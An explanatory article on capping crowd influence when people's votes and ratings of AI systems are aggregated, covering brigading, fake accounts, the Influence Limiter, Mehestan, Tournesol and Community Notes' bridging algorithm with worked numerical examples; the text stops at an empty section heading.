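# Capping crowd influence when aggregating human judgments about AI systems

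## Crowds, experts and three kinds of limit

Aggregating human judgments about AI systems means turning many people's opinions of what a system produced into one result, such as a score, a ranking, a decision to publish or a signal for training the next model. Some opinions come from a crowd of people, usually volunteers or workers on piece rates, who each give a small judgment such as a vote or a rating. Others come from a few experts or editors with special knowledge or an official role, such as the testers at an AI company, the area chairs of a conference or the writers of a rulebook. Because people who want a particular outcome can join an open vote, many aggregation systems limit how far the crowd can move the result, though every such limit also reduces the influence of some honest opinions. Community Notes, through which users of the social network X write and rate corrections to posts,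 and Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by its visitors' votes, limit the crowd in different ways.

### Why ask a crowd, and why keep experts

A program can check the answer to a sum, but not a condolence letter or advice on whether to leave a job. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that a main reason for building the site now called Arena was that a definitive right answer is hard or impossible to establish for many complex tasks, and that fixed lists of test questions miss the open-ended ways people use chatbots. Visitors to the site typed whatever they liked. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages, a wider range than any panel of specialists could have supplied.

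There is also a statistical case for large groups. The Condorcet jury theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The result depends on both conditions, and an internet crowd can fail either.

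The condition of competence may not hold where people like an answer for reasons other than its quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on a test in which a questioner kept pressing it to change its answers, while the version without special instructions scored 59.6%. Nearly 400 participants then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the four versions, and they rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. They never saw the accuracy test, so they may have disliked the model's manner. Flattery also affects judgments of quality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of answers about 9% higher when the AI took their side.

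Training changes what a reader notices. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate degrees in creative writing strongly preferred human prose to a prompted AI's, while 516 college-educated general readers thought the AI wrote better. The gap between the two kinds of reader also depends on the AI. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found a gap of 38.7 percentage points for writing quality when the AI was only prompted, and 6.7 points after it was trained further on the work of the author it was imitating.

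Still, the experts' ratings are not necessarily correct. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared the ratings that three experts and five crowdworkers gave the same 1,600 machine-written summaries. The two panels' average scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072, although each crowdworker agreed well with the other four (about 0.62). The experts' scores separated good summarising systems from bad ones and the crowd's did not, which is a reason to prefer the experts for ranking systems. But the experts had seen one another's first-round scores before giving their final ones, and Narayanan does not argue that either panel was right. On Arena, by contrast, Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts. How much a system should trust its crowd therefore varies with the task and has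 to be determined empirically.

### Four ways for a vote to go wrong

Brigading happens when members of a group agree to vote the same way on a target, regardless of its merits. For example, members of a fan forum for one chatbot might all give its rival the lowest mark. This destroys the independence that the jury theorem assumes, and where votes are visible, the effect can spread to people outside the group. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) added a single random vote to each of tens of thousands of Reddit posts and comments and checked the scores four days later. Excluding the experimenters' own vote, an added up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and an added down-vote lowered a comment's by 37%.

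Fake accounts are extra accounts that one person runs to gain more votes, as when a developer rates a product from forty invented profiles. Researchers call them sybils or shills. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) describes the extreme case, in which an attacker with one more identity than there are honest voters on an item outvotes them all.

A single real user can vote strategically by reporting something other than their real opinion to bring the result closer to what they want. For example, a user who thinks a chatbot deserves 8, and sees its average at 6, gives it 10. Rankings can be manipulated too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters rank four candidates, higher places earn more points, and candidate C beats A by 10 points to 9. One voter who prefers A moves C from second place to last, and A wins by 9 to 8. A rule is strategyproof if nobody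 can gain by misreporting their opinion. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no rule for general elections with three or more candidates is strategyproof, except dictatorship. Rules for numerical ratings can be strategyproof. If the result is the median (the middle rating) and it stands at 6, the user who thinks 8 gains nothing by giving 10, because both ratings are above 6.

Lost signal is true information from honest participants that a limit discards or weakens. For example, a site that ignores accounts less than a month old also ignores an honest newcomer who has found a real fault. The loss can be hard to see because an honest minority and a small brigade may look the same in the data. Disagreement between raters often reflects real differences of interpretation, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that a majority vote can erase them.

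### Limits per person, per bloc and on the whole crowd

A limit per person bounds how far one participant can move the result. A rule of "one account, one vote" does little to limit how far that vote can move it. If an item's only rating is an 8, a single malicious 0 pulls the average down to 4. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits the effect itself, requiring that removing any one voter's ballot change no item's score by more than a fixed amount L. A group of F voters can then shift a score by at most F × L. With L set at 0.02, fifty people can move it by at most one point. Neither the average nor the median meets this requirement when voters may report numbers of any size.

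The guarantee applies per account, so its value depends on how hard it is for one person to open many accounts. Doing so is often cheap. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, phone verification for a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, compared with $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification.

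A limit per bloc caps how far people who usually vote alike can move the result together. Its best-known form is bridging, which scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains that bridging is attractive because many votes aren't enough unless they come from users with opposing viewpoints. To apply a limit per bloc, a system needs past votes to work out who votes alike, and newcomers have none. The limit also discounts people whose votes agree because they are all correct.

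A limit on the whole crowd caps how far all the votes together can move the result from the expert or editorial judgment. The designer might give the crowd a fixed share of the final score, or let it shift the expert's score by at most a set amount. Neither method requires knowing who is honest, who is coordinating or who owns which account. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024) mentions a related measure against mass down-voting, Reddit's cap on the number of down-votes a post can receive.

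### A chatbot that an expert rates 6 out of 10

Suppose an expert gives a chatbot 6 out of 10 and 100 honest users all give it 8. Then 50 brigaders arrive and give it 0. The table compares four rules for computing the result. Its last column shows the highest score each rule allows if everyone in the crowd gives 10.

| Rule | Honest users only | With 50 brigaders | Highest possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
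| Crowd average | 8 | 5.33 | 10 |
| Expert 80%, crowd average 20% | 6.4 | 5.87 | 6.8 |
| Crowd average may move the expert's score by at most 1 point | 7 | 5.33 | 7 |
| Crowd median | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The brigade lowers the plain average by 2.67 points. Giving the crowd a 20% weight cuts that damage to a fifth, 0.53 points, but it cuts the honest users' contribution in the same proportion, so their 8 raises the expert's 6 by only 0.4.

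The 1-point limit does worse here than one might expect. Before the attack, it reduces the crowd's 8 to 7. After the attack, the crowd's average is 5.33, less than a point below the expert's 6, so the limit no longer applies and the result falls by 1.67 points. But the limit does keep the result from falling below 5, even with ten thousand brigaders, who could drag the plain average almost to 0 and the weighted score to about 4.8.

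The median does not move until the brigaders outnumber the honest users. It is still 8 with 99 brigaders but falls to 0 with 101. At the American price, phone verification for 101 fake accounts would cost about $26. A limit per bloc would take effect with fewer brigaders. If a system recognised the brigade and counted it as ten votes, the crowd's average would be 7.27 instead of 5.33, but if the accounts had no shared history, the system would have little evidence linking them.

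Now suppose the expert is wrong and the chatbot deserves a 9. Under the 20% weight, 100 honest nines produce 6.6, and even a crowd that gave only tens could not raise the result above 6.8. Under the 1-point limit, the honest nines produce 7. A million more honest users would change neither result, so the jury theorem's conclusion that larger groups get closer to the truth no longer holds. The plain average would reach 9 without an attack, but adding the 50 zeros would lower it to 6, the same as the expert's mistaken score. The median would stay at 9 even with the zeros.

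Choosing a limit on the whole crowd thus means betting that the expert's errors are smaller than the damage an attack would do. In research on voting with fake accounts, the two sides of that bet are called "sybil safety" and "sybil liveness". *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work that uses the status quo as the fixed point instead of an expert's score. Sybil safety means that fake voters cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine ones, and sybil liveness means that genuine voters can still change it against the will of the fakes. Requiring a larger majority for change provides safety, and liveness is possible until fakes make up a third of the electorate. The 50 brigaders, if they were fake accounts, would be exactly a third of the 150 voters.

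### From pairwise votes to training

Scores out of 10 suit an example, but much of the data on AI systems consists of pairwise votes, in which a person sees two answers and chooses the better one. Chiang and colleagues adopted them because thousands of strangers will not share a marking scheme. People's standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could also declare both answers bad, and the share who did so rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Although these absolute verdicts grew harsher, the stronger model's share of the 2024 votes that did pick a winner stayed flat.

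The Bradley–Terry model is a formula that turns pairwise votes into one strength score per competitor. If A has score a and B has score b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In practice, a computer starts from the recorded votes and searches for the scores that would have made them most likely. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Brigading works here too. If 73 of 100 honest voters prefer A, A leads by about 1, but adding 50 brigaders who all choose B puts B slightly ahead.

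Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such votes to train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Bradley–Terry as the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check. The reward model saves labour because people cannot mark every answer in a training run.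 An early experiment, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the American minimum wage. Because the reward model also scores answers that no person has rated, a bias in a small set of votes can spread well beyond the answers those voters saw.

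## Two algorithms with a proven limit on each rater

Two rating algorithms, the Influence Limiter and Mehestan, have a mathematically proven limit on how far one person can move the result. The Influence Limiter starts each rater with almost no influence and increases it as their ratings turn out to be useful. Mehestan gives every rater the same small influence on every item from their first vote. The algorithms were meant for rating films, news articles and videos, but the mathematics applies equally to ratings of a chatbot's answers.

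### Influence that raters earn

A recommender system predicts what a user will like from other people's ratings, which makes those ratings worth buying. By 2007, publishers could pay a group of users on the news site Digg to vote up an article. Most earlier defences tried to detect fake profiles from their rating patterns. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a method that limits every account's influence until it has proved useful, so the fakes don't need to be identified. They borrowed the idea from prediction markets, where a trader profits by moving the price closer to what eventually happens.

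The algorithm makes predictions for one target user, or for a group of users who all receive the same recommendations. It works in four steps:

1. The system starts with a prediction of how much the target will like an item.
2. Ratings from other people arrive one at a time. Each moves the prediction, and the system records by how much.
3. The target rates the item, which shows how wrong each successive prediction was. A rater gains credit for reducing the error and loses credit for increasing it.
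4. On the next item, the system scales down each rater's influence so that the most harm the rater could do is no greater than their credit so far plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

A rater's balance of credit and allowance can therefore never fall below zero. Over any number of items, a rater can do at most c/n more harm than good.

Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities cannot cause more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. The designer chooses both n and c. In a later summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami note that the guarantee needs no assumption about how many raters are honest. Unlike the median's protection, the Influence Limiter's bound still holds if nine in ten accounts are fake, as long as there are no more than n fake accounts.

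The rule also gives raters who want to maximize their influence a reason to rate honestly, because only accurate ratings build up credit. A rating that repeats what the prediction already reflects adds no credit.

### An honest rater and a hostile one

Suppose the target either likes an item (1) or doesn't (0), and the system's first prediction is always 0.5. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so it starts at 0.25. The designer sets n = 10 and c = 1, which gives every rater a starting balance of 0.1. In this simplified version of the algorithm, each rating moves the prediction towards the rater's opinion by a fraction of the distance between them. That fraction equals the rater's balance, capped at 1.

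In this example, the honest rater is always right and the hostile rater always says the opposite of the truth. They rate separate items to keep the arithmetic simple. The honest rater's "like" on their first item moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.55. The target does like the item, so the error falls from 0.25 to 0.2025 and the rater earns 0.0475.

| Item | Honest rater's balance beforehand | Error removed | Hostile rater's balance beforehand | Error added |
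|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.100 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.096 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.312 | 0.132 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 1.072 | 0.250 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The honest rater has full influence from the eighth item on. The hostile rater's balance roughly halves with each attack, and their total damage never reaches 0.1 however long they continue.

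A more patient attacker could behave exactly like the honest rater for seven items and gain full influence by the eighth. The attacker can then push the prediction for a bad item to 1, which raises the error on that item by 0.75, from 0.25 to 1. The attacker has already removed 0.97 of error, so the system is still better off overall and the theorem holds. But if the attacker cared only about the eighth item, seven honest ratings may have been little effort for that result. The guarantee treats an error on one item as interchangeable with an error on any other. Resnick and Sami deliberately limit net damage instead of damage to each item because this lets informative raters gain influence over time, so the system ignores less of what they know.

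### What the limit costs honest raters

Resnick and Sami point out that a recommender that discarded every rating would be perfectly secure. It is harder to work out how much honest information a robust system has to lose. The honest rater in the example removed 0.97 of error over the first seven items. With full influence from the start, they would have removed 1.75, so the lost signal is 0.78. No more of their signal is lost after the seventh item.

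The loss grows slowly as the designer prepares for larger attacks. The next table shows the same calculation for three values of n, with c fixed at 1.

| Fake accounts the system withstands (n) | Items before full influence | Total lost signal per honest rater |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 13 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 3.54 |

Each tenfold increase in n delays the honest rater by six more items and adds about 1.4 to the lost signal. Resnick and Sami proved that this logarithmic growth holds generally. The Influence Limiter discards at most a constant multiple of log(n/c) of information from each honest rater, totalled over everything the person rates. A system whose raters stay for hundreds of items can therefore tolerate the loss that comes with protection against a thousand fake accounts, which would cost an attacker about $260 at the American price for phone verification.

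Losing information this way is a much bigger problem where people come and go. When n is 1,000, an honest person who rates three items and leaves removes only 0.0024 of error out of a possible 0.75, about a third of one percent of what they could have contributed. A website whose visitors mostly vote once or twice would discard nearly all of the information its crowd provides.

Resnick and Sami also proved that any (n, c)-robust algorithm must, in the worst case, discard at least on the order of log(n/c) of information from each genuine rater. Their proof considers an attacker whose accounts guess at random. If 1,000 accounts each guess whether the target will like ten items, about one of them will get all ten right by luck. The system cannot distinguish that account from a well-informed newcomer. If it granted full influence after ten correct ratings, it would also grant it to the lucky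 guesser, whose next ratings would be noise. It therefore has to limit the influence of both until it has enough ratings to tell them apart. Each doubling of the number of guessers lengthens the best lucky streak by about one item.

The two bounds differ by a constant factor, so a better algorithm might still cut the loss by a fixed proportion. The lower bound describes the worst case, so a particular crowd may lose less. But if anybody can open accounts without limit, log(n/c) grows without bound as n grows, and the newcomer never finishes waiting. Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender robust against unlimited fake accounts must discard all information from genuine raters. Something outside the algorithm, such as a fee or an identity check, therefore has to keep the number of accounts finite.

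### Damage through later predictions

Resnick and Sami acknowledge that the word "immediate" in the definition of robustness leaves a gap. The Influence Limiter attributes to a rater only the change in the prediction right after their own rating, but a rating can also affect how the system interprets later ones. A hostile rating might barely move the current prediction and yet cause the software to misinterpret the next honest rating. The error then appears when the honest rating arrives, so the algorithm attributes it to the honest rater.

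Traders in prediction markets can try the same trick by misleading later traders and profiting from their mistakes. Resnick and Sami consider this difficult in a market but a more serious threat in a recommender system, because recommenders typically use well-known formulas and an attacker can work out in advance what effect a rating will have.

Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, closed the gap for a narrower problem. In their model, each item is like a coin with an unknown bias, and each honest rater reports the result of one independent toss. The mathematics also covers other standard probability distributions. Attackers can report whatever they like before, between or after the honest raters, but they can't see later reports. Each rater's influence depends on a budget, which grows when their reports improve the forecast.

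The proof uses the fact that the order of the reports doesn't affect the final forecast, only how the system divides credit and blame among the raters. Kutty and Sami show that an attacker gets more credit, or less blame, by reporting after an honest rater than by reporting before. The worst case is therefore an attack in which all the false reports come last, and the attackers' budgets already limit the damage from such an attack. This bounds the total shortfall compared with an imaginary algorithm that knows who is honest.

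The assumptions are demanding. The system's starting beliefs about the items must be accurate, and after each item it must receive the coin's true bias, not just the result of another toss. A film recommender gets only the equivalent of a toss, which is that one user liked one film. For most opinions about AI answers, nobody reveals anything like a true bias, so the gap remains open in the cases that matter most here.

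*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proves a related guarantee for a different kind of decision. Users repeatedly accept or reject an interaction, such as a purchase from an online seller, and receive a payoff between −1 and 1 if they accept. The system performs almost as well as if honest users pooled all their experience, and adding malicious users does very little damage, even when they form a large majority. It performs nearly as well as possible after a constant number of interactions per user. Like the Influence Limiter, it depends on feedback about whether a choice was good. Christiano later co-wrote the 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, a setting where that feedback is often missing.

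### A fixed limit on every item

Allouah and colleagues study a limit that doesn't depend on any later check. They address sparse voting, where there are far more items than any one person can rate. A given video or chatbot answer may have scores from only a few honest voters, or from none. Protection that relies on an honest majority does not help with an item that only an attacker has rated.

Their requirement is the limit of L per voter described earlier. They call it L-Lipschitz resilience, after the mathematician's term for a function whose output cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of its input. In symbols, for every possible set of votes, every voter n and every item a,

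|score of a with n's votes − score of a without n's votes| ≤ L.

The mean fails this test. If four people give an item 5, a fifth can bring the average to 100 by reporting 480. Capping the scale at 10 prevents this, but an attacker still sets the score of any item that has no other votes.

The median also fails on that item, since the median of one vote is that vote. It can fail with a large electorate too. If 1,000 people give an item 0 and 1,000 give it 10, one more voter decides whether the median is 0 or 10.

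Allouah and colleagues replace it with what they call the quadratically regularized median:

score = argmin over z of [ z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θ| ].

Here θ stands for each vote in turn, and "argmin" means the value of z that makes the expression smallest. Minimizing the sum alone would give the ordinary median. The term z²/(2L) penalizes moving away from zero.

The formula works like a balance of forces on the score. Each voter pulls the score towards their own vote with a force of 1, however far away it is. A spring pulls the score back towards zero with a force of z/L. The score settles where these forces balance, at L times (votes above it minus votes below it), unless it reaches a vote first and stops there.

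With L = 1, the score is 1 when a single voter votes 10, 5 when five voters do, and 10 when ten or more do. The next table compares the rule with the mean and median when attackers vote −10.

| Votes on the item | Mean | Median | Regularized median, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attacker at −10 | −10 | −10 | −1 |
| 5 honest voters at 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 honest at 10, 5 attackers at −10 | 4.1 | 10 | 7 |
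| 12 honest at 10, 11 attackers at −10 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 |
| 12 honest at 10, 13 attackers at −10 | −0.4 | −10 | −1 |

In the third row, twelve honest voters push the score up and five attackers push it down, so the regularized median is 12 − 5 = 7. The ordinary median does better in this case because a hostile minority has no effect on it. But when the number of attackers rises from eleven to thirteen, the ordinary median swings from 10 to −10, while the regularized median moves by only 2. The ordinary median is therefore the better choice for a designer who expects an honest majority on every item. The regularized median is useful when some items will lack an honest majority and nobody knows which ones.

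Items with few votes lose signal. With L = 1, an excellent item that three people rate at 10 gets a score of 3, while a mediocre one that thirty people rate at 5 gets 5. A smaller L gives better protection but makes this problem worse. At L = 0.1, an item needs a hundred voters to reach 10.

The formula also allows a designer to make the spring pull towards an expert's score instead of zero. Suppose L is 0.02 for the earlier chatbot, which an expert rates 6 and 100 honest users rate 8. The honest users can move the score by 100 × 0.02 = 2 points, which brings it to 8. If 50 brigaders then vote 0, they cancel half of that pull and the score falls to 7, compared with 5.33 for the plain average. If the chatbot deserves a 9, 100 honest votes of 9 bring the score to 8, and 150 bring it to 9. A fixed cap on the whole crowd's influence would never have let the score reach 9. Without such a cap,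 though, enough fake accounts can move the score anywhere.

### Putting voters on a common scale

People use rating scales differently, so a 6 may be high praise from one person and the score another gives to anything tolerable. When everybody rates everything, a system can rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and then combine them. But Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods that adjust each person's ratings separately cannot work in general when ratings are sparse.

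Their small example shows the difficulty. Four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One voter rates the first three as −3, −2 and 0. Another rates the last three as 0, 4 and 6. The two voters agree perfectly about the items but use different scales. Rescaling each voter's ratings to run from 0 to 1 gives the following.

| Item | True score | First voter, stretched | Second voter, stretched |
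|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | no rating |
| B | −1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| D | 2 | no rating | 1 |

The voters now appear to disagree about B and C. The first voter's best item also gets the same score as the second voter's best, although D is better than C.

Mehestan, an algorithm from Allouah and colleagues, corrects this by comparing voters with each other. It first stretches each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. For each pair of items that two voters have both rated, it then compares the gaps between their scores. In the example, both voters put 0.67 between B and C, so their units already match. Next it compares the levels. The second voter is 0.33 lower on both shared items, so it raises all of that voter's scores by 0.33. The four items then score 0, 0.33, 1 and 1.33, which have the same spacing as the true scores. Finally, it combines the adjusted scores for each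 item with the regularized median.

Because each voter's ratings help determine everyone else's scale, a hostile voter could also use these comparisons to distort an honest person's scores without rating the same final target. Mehestan therefore limits influence in the scaling steps as well. It uses a mean that cuts off votes too far from the regularized median, with a cut-off that widens as more people vote. With L = 1 and all votes between −10 and 10, this gives the ordinary mean once 80 people have voted. Mehestan runs each limited step at L/7, so that one person's total effect across all the steps is at most L.

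Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers a unanimous opinion despite missing ratings and different scales, on two conditions. Every pair of voters must have scored at least two of the same items, with each voter giving those two items different scores, and every item needs enough voters. An item has enough if it has at least (8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)² voters, where the gaps are differences between the items' true scores. For the four items above, with L = 0.1, this is 1,280 voters per item, and halving L doubles the number.

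In practice the algorithm seems to need far fewer. Allouah and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items, giving each honest voter their own scale. To imitate people who choose what to rate, they removed ratings of the best fifth of the items for half of the voters, and ratings of the worst fifth for the other half. They measured how closely each method's scores correlated with the true scores over 20 repetitions. The plain median failed to recover the true scores, while Mehestan recovered them well once voters had rated enough items. When ratings were very scarce, Mehestan did worse than stretching each person's scale and taking the median, because too few voters had items in common.

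Setting L at 0.1 made the results only slightly worse when everyone was honest. With attackers present, the results were clearly better than with no limit. The attackers rated every item, while honest voters rated about 8% of them. If 15 of the 150 voters were hostile, a typical item would have had about 11 honest ratings and 15 hostile ones. The test was hard because hostile ratings could outnumber honest ones, but easier in that the attackers all submitted the same random scores. An attacker who chose scores to exploit the algorithm might do more harm, up to the proven limit.

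A guarantee that applies only when voters are unanimous is also weak, since real voters disagree. A stronger guarantee would be that the algorithm finds any opinion shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient algorithm can provide this. They also leave open whether stronger protection always requires more voters or whether that is a weakness of Mehestan in particular. The fixed limit therefore doesn't yet have a lower bound like Resnick and Sami's, which establishes how much any algorithm of their kind must lose.

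### Limits in use on Tournesol

Tournesol is an open-source platform on which volunteers compare YouTube videos to produce public recommendations. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, one of Mehestan's designers, belongs to the association that runs it. Tournesol's scoring process first sets each account's voting weight. An account gets more weight if its email address is from a domain where it is hard to open many accounts, and also if other contributors trust it.

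The software then turns each contributor's pairwise votes into that person's own set of scores, using a generalised form of the Bradley–Terry model. An adapted version of Mehestan puts these scores on a common scale, and a final step combines them into a public score for each video. Keeping each contributor's scores separate until the end provides a natural place to limit one person's influence, which a model that pooled everyone's comparisons from the start would lack.

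Partial voting rights also reduce what an attacker gains by opening extra accounts. Allouah and colleagues extend their guarantee to voters with different weights, so an account with a tenth of a vote can move a score by at most a tenth of L. If a platform gave unverified accounts that weight, an attacker would need ten of them to match one verified person. An honest newcomer without a recognised email address or any contacts on the platform would also lose nine tenths of their influence.

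### Earned or fixed influence

Under a fixed limit, a group of fake accounts can do as much damage to each of a thousand items as to one. They can also repeat the attack indefinitely, because the algorithm does not reduce their influence for having been wrong. Under the Influence Limiter, the same accounts would use up their allowance early and then have to contribute useful ratings before they could do more harm. But fixed limits protect a single important item better. Under Mehestan, the patient attacker who saved up credit for seven items could never move one score by more than L, whatever their record.

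The two algorithms also treat honest raters differently. Mehestan gives a first-time visitor as much weight as someone with years of accurate ratings, which suits a crowd of occasional voters but wastes the regulars' knowledge. Earned influence makes use of that knowledge but is less suited to occasional voters.

The methods also handle strategic voting differently. The Influence Limiter rewards accuracy, at least for raters who want influence. With the regularized median, as with the ordinary one, a rater gains nothing by exaggerating on a single item. Mehestan is harder to assess because its scaling steps let a person's ratings of one item affect how the system scales their ratings of others. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether it is strategyproof.

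The choice often depends on whether ratings can be checked later, because raters can earn influence only if there is a target whose verdict counts as correct. For a film recommendation, the target is the user who watches the film. For the quality of a chatbot's advice, a company might use its expert testers as the target and give the most influence to the crowd members who best predicted the experts' ratings. That would keep out brigades and random guessers, but it would also take influence away from users who noticed something the experts missed, and learning what experts miss is often the reason for asking a crowd. Community Notes, which also weights raters by their track record, has to choose a standard of correctness for political claims on which its users disagree.

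## How Community Notes limits the influence of one side

Community Notes uses agreement between people who usually disagree as its standard of correctness. This method, called bridging, limits the influence of each bloc of raters. X combines it with several other limits, some of which apply to individual raters.

### From proposal to display

Volunteer contributors write notes of a sentence or two on why a post may be misleading, usually with a link to a source. Contributors need a phone number from a trusted carrier, and newcomers can only rate other people's notes. They can write their own once their rating score reaches 5, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). The score rises when a rating matches the status the note eventually gets, and falls when it doesn't.

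While the note is still hidden from the general public, other contributors rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. Some come across the note while using X, and others respond to a notification or browse a feed of notes that need ratings.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the remaining steps. X recalculates the scores of about 3 million notes every hour. A note that meets all the conditions for display first appears as a preview, which X says lasts 30 to 60 minutes, so that more contributors can rate it. The note then appears under the post for everyone, but later ratings can still remove it until its status locks two weeks after submission. Only about one in ten proposed notes is displayed publicly.

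### Why X does not simply count votes

In the pilot version, which Twitter launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a note passed if 84% of its ratings were Helpful. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team behind the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that they moved away from counting votes because the code and the ratings are public, so anyone can work out how many more votes a note needs. The team spent a long time on variants of PageRank, the formula Google used to rank web pages by their links, before finding that bridging did best in its tests. The bridging algorithm replaced the 84% rule on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

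A count also favours whichever side submits more ratings. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, reports that most ratings came from people who found the note while using Twitter normally. People who followed a post's author were therefore more likely than others to rate the notes on it. Even without brigading, the author's supporters could easily be a majority of the raters.

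Wojcik and colleagues compared the two methods in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes that passed the 84% rule. Democrats found the new algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by other methods, and Republicans about 10 points more. The survey covered only 38 notes, and the researchers worked for Twitter, but the results fit the idea that a vote count had favoured one side.

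The designers also had a reason that has little to do with manipulation. Coleman, who runs the project, argues in the interview that there may be no point in showing a correct note if half its readers will consider it unfair, because it won't inform them and may reduce their trust in other notes. On this view, withholding a true note that only one side accepts is sometimes right. Someone who wants a public record of what is false would consider withholding it a loss of useful information.

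### The formula

The algorithm predicts the rating that each person will give each note:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the generosity of rater u compared with other raters.
- i_n, the note's intercept, is how helpful people find note n beyond what the other terms explain.
- f_u is the rater's position on a line of viewpoints, with 0 as the neutral point, and f_n is the note's lean along the same line. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

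A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings people have given, without any information about their politics. Raters end up close on the line to people who have judged the same notes similarly and far from people who have judged them differently.

To qualify for display, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a lean between −0.5 and 0.5. The lean condition excludes notes that appeal strongly to one side, even if their intercept is high enough.

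### Ninety raters against ten

A small example shows why having more raters doesn't by itself help one side. If we leave out μ, the raters' generosity and the penalties described below, the formula becomes a straight line, with the rater's position on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The note's intercept is the line's height at the neutral position, and its lean is the slope.

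Suppose ninety raters at position −0.5 approve a note, giving it 1, and ten raters at +0.5 reject it, giving it 0. The raw average is 0.9. The line fitted to these votes falls from 1 at −0.5 to 0 at +0.5, so its height at the neutral position is 0.5. If the larger side had 90,000 members instead of ninety, the raw average would rise to 0.9999, but the line would not move.

| Larger side (90 raters) | Smaller side (10 raters) | Raw average | Line at neutral | Slope |
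|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approve | All reject | 0.90 | 0.50 | −1 |
| All approve | 5 approve | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| All approve | All approve | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 45 approve | All approve | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| All reject | All approve | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |

In this example, the result is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so each side has half the influence, however many people belong to it. A rater on the smaller side who switches from rejecting to approving raises the result by 0.05, while one on the larger side raises it by less than 0.006. Each vote on the smaller side therefore counts for more, which makes an account there more valuable to an attacker.

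The result depends on how far raters are from the neutral point, as well as which side they are on. If the ninety approving raters were at −0.2 and the ten rejecting raters at 0.8, the line's value at the neutral point would be 0.8, because the approving raters are closer to that point.

The 0.5 in the first row isn't directly comparable with X's threshold of 0.40, because X's model attributes part of each approval to μ and the raters' generosity rather than to the intercept. In any case, a slope of −1 is well outside the permitted range for a note's lean.

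### Penalties for high scores

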